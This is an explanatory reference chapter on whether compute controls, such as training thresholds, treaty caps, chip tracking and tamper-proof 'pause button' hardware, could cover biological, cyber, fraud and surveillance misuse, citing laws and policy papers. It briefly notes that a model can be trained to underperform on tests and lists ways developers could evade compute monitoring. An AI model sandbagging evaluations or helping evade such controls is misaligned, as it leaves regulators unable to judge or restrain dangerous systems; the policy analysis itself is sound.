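# Whether one compute-based control could cover several kinds of AI misuse

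## Compute controls, harm chains and what it means to cover a threat

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, and some countries restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips. Specialists call these measures compute governance. Part of their appeal is that a single rule might guard against biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and surveillance at once, because the same chips can train models that help with any of them. Whether it would do so depends on how each misuse comes about and which part of it needs a large amount of compute.

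### Counting compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is the FLOP needed to run the finished model, and it grows with the number and length of the model's outputs.

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper that introduced the GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the basic cost: each token takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter. Passing one token through a model with N active parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training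 Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the cost of that pass at roughly twice the forward one. The sum is 6N for each training token, and with D training tokens the two standard approximations are:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token generated

Figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek for its V4-Pro model illustrate both formulas. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", so only 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for training, excluding any later refinement of the model. The second gives 98 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 9.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. On these figures, the training run used as much compute as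 about 96 billion such answers.

Both formulas leave out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the compute per token as 2N plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Leaving attention out usually changes the total only slightly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. They recommend more detailed formulas if developers start training mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

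One can also estimate training compute without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A cloud company could make the same calculation from its billing records.

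The hardware method also shows how much more compute training takes than answering a question. *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. At 40%, a run the size of V4-Pro's would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about four weeks. At the same rate, the arithmetic for a single 1,000-token answer would occupy one chip for a quarter of a second, although a model that large needs many chips to fit in memory.

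Training and inference are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each answer, another to compare it with a reference model, and then the usual training compute. The total is about 10N per token, of which 4N is the same kind of work as inference. The amount of compute counted also depends on accounting rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a developer who trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger parent model need not count the compute that went into the parent. The guidelines accept an error of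 30% either way.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the argument for governing AI through compute its present form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and they credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as a forerunner. Their case rests on four properties that distinguish compute from the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need.

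Compute is detectable because large training runs take thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict; the United States government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

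Sastry and colleagues attach caveats to several of these. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one reveals nothing about the models inside. The market is concentrated now, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which this makes hardware controls feasible is already narrowing.

A larger reservation is that the four properties show a government could control compute, but not whether a particular misuse needs much of it. The argument for the second point relies on a separate observation that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The paper concedes that small-scale uses of compute can pose major risks and need other remedies.

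### Four controls under one name

Proposals to "limit compute" can mean at least four things:

- A training threshold acts on the developer of a model above a set amount of training compute, who must then report, test or take other precautions before or after the run.
- A training cap acts on the training run, which the authority forbids in advance, or halts, if it would exceed a set amount.
- Limits on who may buy chips act on the sale and export of hardware, often years before anyone decides what to run on it.
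- Checks and monitoring where chips are in use act on the customer and the workload, at the moment of rental and while the job runs.

The European Union's AI Act sets a training threshold, but a company that crosses it may continue training. Caps exist mostly as proposals; Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues in which tamper-proof chips would stop working after a fixed number of operations. American export controls are limits on purchasing. The last control usually takes the form of a customer check, in which a cloud or model provider verifies the customer's identity and intended use, much as banks do.

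These controls also reach different kinds of compute. A threshold or cap on training does not directly affect someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own hardware, because that person trains nothing. Purchase limits and customer checks can also affect inference, but Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to work less well on small deployments. Inference takes up most AI compute, yet a single user can do a lot of it with far fewer chips than training requires.

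### Harm chains and bottlenecks

Misuse of AI usually involves more than one step. A harm chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed before the misuse causes damage, and a bottleneck is the step or input that is scarcest for the person attempting the misuse.

To counterfeit money, for example, a forger must obtain suitable paper, reproduce the design and pass the notes to shopkeepers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forger has a 5% chance of getting the paper, then a 90% chance of reproducing the design, and then a 50% chance of passing the notes. The chance of completing the whole chain is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.25%. Paper is the bottleneck, so a perfect scanner, which would raise the second figure to 100%, would raise the total only to 2.5%. A supplier of good paper who raised the first figure to 50% would raise the total to 22.5%, ten times the original.

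Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or the fall in cost, that AI gives over other available means. The example shows why a large improvement at one step can bring little uplift over the whole chain. For harms that offenders repeat thousands of times, such as fraud, it makes more sense to assess the chain by cost per victim than by the chance of a single success.

A control can work even if it isn't at the bottleneck. If the police could cut the forger's chance of reproducing the design from 90% to 9%, the total would fall tenfold, even though the design was never the bottleneck. This works only if the forger has no substitute. A skilled engraver, or a scanner bought before the rule came in, would restore the old odds. The equivalent substitutes for compute are a model someone else has already trained, a smaller specialised model, or a method that uses no AI at all.

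### Three tests of cover

A control can be useful in general and still do nothing about a particular danger. Judging whether it covers that danger requires a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. A state laboratory and a lone amateur seeking the same weapon need separate threat models, and a control may cover only one of them. The following chapters assess each pairing of control and threat model by need, selectivity and timeliness. These tests are this reference's own way of organizing the evidence, not a legal standard or an established framework.

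A control meets the test of need if the person in the threat model must use compute that the control reaches, and would fail or face much higher costs without that compute. Training a dangerous model may take an enormous amount of compute while using it takes very little, so a training cap could prevent the model from being made but be useless once a copy is in circulation. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that are dangerous at low compute among the weaknesses of their approach. A biological AI model, trained mainly on data such as protein or genome sequences, could be one.

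Selectivity means that the control largely spares lawful users. Rules for very large training runs have started with an advantage here, because few organisations conduct such runs. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. That number will have changed since. A rule on ordinary inference would affect nearly all of the very large number of people who use AI applications. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Heim points out that cloud companies built their business on not knowing what customers run, though they do know how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

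Timeliness requires that the authority can act before the damage occurs. Training thresholds do fairly well, at least in theory. Erben and colleagues observe that developers can estimate training compute before they begin and know it before they release the model. But an authority that learns of a run in time still has to decide how to respond, and it cannot recall copies of the model once the developer has published the parameters. A cloud company is better placed because it can cut off a customer's access at any time. Heim contrasts this with an exported chip, over which the seller has much less control.

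A control has to pass all three tests to cover a threat model, though it can pass each one to a greater or lesser degree. Improving a control on one test can also make it worse on another. If a government lowers a training threshold to catch smaller dangerous models, it also catches more harmless ones, so the control does better on need but worse on selectivity. Waiting for clear signs of bad intent spares more lawful users but leaves less time to act.

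People take three broad positions on how many kinds of misuse one control could cover. Supporters of a single limit on training hold that the most dangerous capabilities come from the largest training runs, so stopping or restricting those runs would reduce several kinds of misuse together. Others would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that merit closer study, then base restrictions on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field. Advocates of separate controls would have governments act on the scarce step in each harm chain, whether or not that step involves compute.

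## The case for one limit on training large models

A general model that writes good code and explains technical subjects clearly might help one user plan a cyberattack, another work towards a biological weapon and a third draft scam messages. If no developer trains that model, none of them can use it. Supporters of a single limit therefore argue that by restricting training, a government can keep the most capable models out of many kinds of misuse at once. The limit helps only where offenders have no good substitute for the model.

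The detailed proposals come mainly from people who worry more about losing control of AI than about misuse. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early treaty that would ban developing systems above an agreed amount of compute anywhere in the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a much fuller draft treaty. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people could support it without sharing the fear of losing control.

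### Threats nobody has described

A limit on compute doesn't require a list of threats, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make this the main reason to limit compute instead. They point out that aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of known failures, but advanced AI has no such record and may fail in ways that nobody can predict.

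Timing is another reason to limit training compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that governments often learn of a capability only after training or even release, by which time someone may have stolen the model.

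This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it applies only to unknown threats that come from large training runs. A training cap would not address an equally unforeseen danger from a small specialised model or from a new way of using an old one. The argument also does not establish where to set the cap. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set their cap low for that reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use tests to adjust the cap. Regulators would lower it whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors, and would leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

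### Why the limit falls on training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also written at MIRI, gives the practical reason for acting before a model exists. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips), but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few.

Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit they use to compare chips of different speeds. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Authorities can therefore see where frontier models are trained, but a trained model can be run almost anywhere.

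Copying makes it harder still to control a model after training. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save intermediate versions. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove this to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Controlling the model after training would mean monitoring every small cluster able to run it. Barnett cautions that the sharp distinction between training and running a model reflects current methods and may not last.

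The advantage is smaller at the cap Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach it. By the same arithmetic, 100 chips would need about four months and 1,000 chips about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, which are in the range that Scher and colleagues doubt is easy to detect. Barnett's figure of 10,000 or more chips is for models well above the cap. The need to find these smaller clusters is why the proposed regime involves much more than a legal limit.

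### The regime, step by step

Barnett takes his regime from the draft treaty. It begins with limits on the size of training runs:

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

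DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times the proposed cap. For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

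Next, each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors at the declared facilities would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If they could not verify this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

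The authorities would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Member states could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Chip-making equipment would face stricter rules even among members, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave.

A cap on compute would still lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general models, on training spread over many sites and on better AI chips. It allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way to make the cap last without them. Enforcement would include interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and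 colleagues consider this feasible partly because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

These measures depend on international verification. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem: nobody wants a machine that goes rogue, but each side sees benefits in more capable AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under their draft agreement, the governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

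### The pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop the same kind of training run, but they would build more of the enforcement into the chips. In their most ambitious design, each chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor that counts the chip's operations. The processor attaches a digital receipt to every intermediate result, so an inspector could add up all the compute behind a finished model. The hardware would halt any run that was about to exceed its limit. Under a simpler scheme, offline licensing, each chip receives a budget of operations. Once it has used them up, it stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence.

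They would combine these devices with a registry of chip production, a record of each chip's owners, customer checks at cloud companies, export controls and production quotas. They argue that the scheme needs technical, tracking and legal measures, and would fail if any one of the three were missing.

The sealed processor needs several more years of research. Licensing could begin within about a year through updates to existing chips, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with the software or forge a licence. Either method could fail if a developer split a large run into many jobs, each below the limit. The draft treaty relies less on future hardware but would need inspectors to work inside data centres.

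The proposals also differ in how they deal with progress in algorithms. None of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues list restricts research. Instead, an expert panel would revise the threshold, which would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Their pause button would therefore still cover the training runs that misuse requires, but it would also cover more harmless ones. The draft treaty tries to avoid this trade-off by slowing algorithmic research.

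Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest a control on finished models, which they call model locking. Chips would encrypt the parameters during training, and the developer could not release the model until an outside body supplied the key. This could hinder theft and early release. They acknowledge that it would not stop a developer from misusing its own model internally.

### Two conditions and how they fail

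According to Barnett, a training cap works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models developers can train below the cap are not dangerous.

The first condition fails if developers can get enough compute elsewhere, for instance by smuggling chips, getting them from factories outside the tracking system, or linking many small clusters into one distributed training run. Chip owners might also deceive the monitors. The second condition fails if better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap. With enough such progress, the first condition fails too, because a developer would no longer need a large cluster. Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer GPU.

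Longer inference is another way around the second condition. "Reasoning" models improve their answers by doing more computation while they run, so a model that is harmless in ordinary use could become dangerous when someone runs it with much more computation. Barnett notes that this might still require a cluster large enough to be monitored.

The second condition is also harder to meet when a cap is meant to cover several kinds of misuse, because it must hold for each kind. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might prevent the training of the most capable general models but still allow a small, dangerous biological AI model. To cover both, the authority would have to set the cap by the harm that needs the least compute, which would make the cap less selective. The draft treaty's middle band partly addresses this problem because officials can examine the training data and test the finished model, but they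 are then judging capabilities rather than relying on compute alone.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including political ones such as company lobbying, public dependence on AI and war between the United States and China. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last five are continued progress in algorithms, new and cheaper approaches to AI, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

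Barnett recommends acting early because he expects no clear warning before a point of no return. This is reasonable advice for preparations that take little money or effort. It is a weaker argument for imposing the cap itself, because if no evidence can show how close the danger is, a government cannot tell whether it has acted decades too soon.

### Misuse with models that already exist

Barnett applies his conditions to models he calls "catastrophically dangerous". A model qualifies if it could directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that helps with biological weapons might qualify. But a model can be very useful for fraud, propaganda or surveillance without coming near this standard, so the cap could succeed on Barnett's terms while all three continued.

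The regime would let people keep using existing models. Barnett argues that none of them is catastrophically dangerous and that banning their use would make restraint far more expensive. The first claim may not hold for long, and the growing cyber abilities of existing models are an obvious reason to keep checking it. If a model did become catastrophically dangerous, authorities would have to monitor inference even on small clusters, which he thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

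Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models, and they concede that preventing people from using these is not feasible. They hope instead to prevent large modifications through the limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

By the usual formula for training compute, a limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow someone to train V4-Pro on about 340 billion more tokens. Training it on a tenth of that, 34 billion tokens, would require no report. These limits could stop someone from turning an old model into a far more capable one. They would still allow someone to adapt it to write scam messages or political propaganda, which should take only a small fraction of the permitted training.

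The cap would not stop a person who already has an adequate model, because that person does not need a new one. It would work better against someone who is waiting for a more capable model, provided that states adopt the cap before anyone trains such a model.

Holding offenders to roughly their present tools could still help considerably. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems but has not yet helped to secure them all. A cap adopted before that period would give defenders more time but deny them better models that might help, so the benefit depends on how much they can achieve with existing ones. Offenders would also still make some progress, since a new prompting method can make an old model perform much better.

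### Costs, lost benefits and power

Scher and colleagues set out many of the objections to their proposed agreement themselves. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They reply that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction, and that governments accept nowhere near this much risk in nuclear power or other fields. To limit the loss, the agreement would let people keep using current AI services and allow its technical body to exempt projects such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

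The strength of this reply depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify very large losses, but a reduction in fraud could not. A government worried only about misuse would have to weigh the lost medical, scientific and economic benefits against the biological, cyber and other harms the cap would prevent, excluding those that existing models already make possible. It could not use the 10% figure, which concerns something else.

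Such a government might prefer Belfield's less burdensome proposal. Developers would notify the authorities before a frontier training run, then in later stages submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain approval. Auditors would check large data centres, and companies that refused oversight would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, and he would raise it over time so that it affected only the largest companies. This is much more selective, but regulators would have to recognise a dangerous run before it began, and Belfield accepts that governments often discover capabilities only afterwards. He also says his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped bringing reliable gains, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

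Scher and colleagues also address the objection that their plan could help authoritarian governments, since it centralises AI infrastructure and allows officials to monitor training runs and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled economic and military power. They propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards, and note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research.

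That comparison is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. To others, the new powers are a definite drawback, while the danger is uncertain. The objection is especially hard to answer when the misuse is surveillance. The likely offender is often a government, and under the draft treaty governments would help run the monitoring and could keep using existing models on declared chips.

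Some critics would rather build defences and adapt, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defence. They also reject waiting for clearer evidence before pausing, because a limit on training is no longer enough once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm when someone runs it.

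Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett and two MIRI colleagues found that most plans for a halt rely on technical measures that are far from ready, and most also need restrictions on open release. Scher and colleagues would therefore introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between states. Barnett recommends that governments begin by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring technology, following AI capabilities and opening talks between the United States and China. He expects the costs to be relatively small. These steps would keep a cap possible, but would not by themselves remove anyone's access to a capable model.

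## The case for compute as a first filter before capability tests

Supporters of compute as a first filter would use it only to choose which models to test, and would base restrictions on the test results. A training cap, by contrast, treats the amount of compute as if it measured danger. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the first-filter position at length. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion from a legal perspective, though Heim co-wrote both papers.

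### A crude measure that is available early

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting data. A lower loss usually brings more capabilities, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these links is exact. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

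Heim and Koessler still recommend compute as a first filter, partly because developers can estimate it before training and cloud companies can check it. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, but cutting compute to stay below a threshold normally produces a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small organisations. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler consider optimistic, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

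Capability evaluations measure danger more directly than compute does, but they cost more and cannot begin until there is a model to test. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, since a slightly different prompt might reveal it.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this trade-off that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and easier to reverse the duties based on it should be. Unnecessary tests waste some money, but an unnecessary ban deprives society of the model. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there.

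### From the count to the tests

Under this design, the developer estimates the training compute in advance and notifies the authority if the run will cross the compute threshold. It also takes the precautions that cannot wait for testing, above all protecting the parameters from theft. Evaluators then test the model separately for each dangerous ability, such as helping a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a defended network. The results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. If the tests and a wider risk assessment show little danger, the developer may drop its earlier precautions.

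A single compute threshold can thus trigger tests for several kinds of misuse, but the protection against each kind depends on both the threshold and the tests. For example, using invented figures, if 90% of the models dangerous in cyberattacks are above the threshold and the tests detect 80% of those, the scheme would find 72% of all such models. If only 20% of the models dangerous in another field are above the threshold, even perfect tests would find no more than 20%.

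Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, defends compute as a first filter and responds to critics who would measure dangerous capabilities directly instead. Without some filter, developers would have to run long and expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. The essay defends thresholds only for "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that no model has yet but the largest may soon acquire. It accepts that compute thresholds are unsuitable for addressing racial bias or sexual images made without consent. Heim and Koessler likewise want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute, because discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

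The argument about start-ups is a good one against testing every model, but it is weaker against testing small models only in fields where they are dangerous, since that would also spare most developers.

Some critics fear that developers could hide large training runs by spreading them over many sites. Transformer considers this very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. This is plausible for frontier models, but developers of cheap models have no need to hide their runs, which fall below the threshold anyway. Other critics point to models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain ability from computation after the main training run. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference. Counting inference would make the filter harder to apply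 in advance, because nobody knows before release how much compute users will devote to a problem.

### The thresholds in law

Legislators have drawn their lines at different levels and attached different duties to them:

| Measure | Training compute | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
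| US Executive Order 14110, general models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Above 10²³ operations | The same reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final version | Above 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million | Safety duties, including evaluations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
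| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | In force |

The EU's compute threshold comes closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. A developer whose model crosses it, or will cross it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The model is then presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it doesn't despite its compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An annex to the AI Act lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

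Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which training is counted. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6% below the EU AI Act's threshold. The Act also counts later refinement, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that this usually adds about 1% to the compute of the main run, though up to about 14% in one large case. V4-Pro could therefore be on either side of the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines accept a 30% error in compute estimates, which is much larger than the 6% gap.

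Heim and Koessler would leave later refinement out of the compute count, because many companies fine-tune the same model and a recount each time would burden them all. But they also cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as five to twenty times more training compute. They would set the threshold with such gains in mind and test the improved model, but the testing works only if the original model was above the threshold.

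In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report, but not to test or adopt particular safeguards. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules. Pistillo and colleagues describe the fate of those rules as uncertain, because a later order called for a review of everything done under Biden's order.

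California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered the models in the table and versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether cost and the number of computations should decide which models the state regulates. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk centres on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition. The paper adds that California can penalise a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, so the compute threshold brings a company under the law but doesn't set what level of danger is too high. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according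 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

### A separate line for biology

Executive Order 14110 set its biological threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10²⁶. In doing so, the drafters conceded that the same amount of compute can mean very different levels of danger, depending on the data. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every biological AI model of the time, while one of 10²³ would have covered far too many models. Pistillo and colleagues count more than 200 models of all kinds above 10²³, up from two in 2017.

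The lower line applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". A general model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences, would have used 9 × 10²⁴ operations on that data. That is ninety times the lower line, but neither line would have covered the model, because its total was below the general line and its training data was not primarily biological.

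Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models. There is little research on whether more compute reliably makes these models more dangerous, and for specialised tools the quality of the data may matter more. They also ask how many developers a threshold would affect. Specialised tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so many laboratories could exceed a threshold low enough to be useful. By July 2024, one biological model had an estimated training compute above 10²³ operations.

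### What specialists think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about compute thresholds. Researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and fewer people answered the later ones.

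| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be thresholds based on capabilities | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be thresholds based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two levels of compute threshold | 0.24 |
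| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Participants preferred the filter to a single limit, but without much enthusiasm. They disagreed more about whether to define any thresholds by compute than about any other statement in the survey. People from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). More than 12% answered "I don't know" when asked about a single compute threshold, and slightly more did so for two or more levels.

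Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds of any kind are a suitable tool, so their questions may have led respondents to accept them. Respondents came largely from the OECD's network of experts. The results show what an informed group thought in late 2024 but cannot establish whether a filter catches dangerous models.

Participants also had doubts about the capability tests that would follow the compute count, agreeing strongly (1.21) that the limitations of current evaluations make it hard to set capability thresholds.

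### Setting a limit for each kind of harm

A model that has passed through the filter needs a standard to meet. AI companies have written their own, and Anterola and colleagues tried to turn them into common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. Their thresholds concern capabilities, so they belong after the compute count. For misuse, they begin with the expected yearly harm from each route an attacker might take:

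expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each route, the calculation subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. It then adds up the differences and multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and lower for restricted access. It can be higher if the developer publishes the parameters, because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

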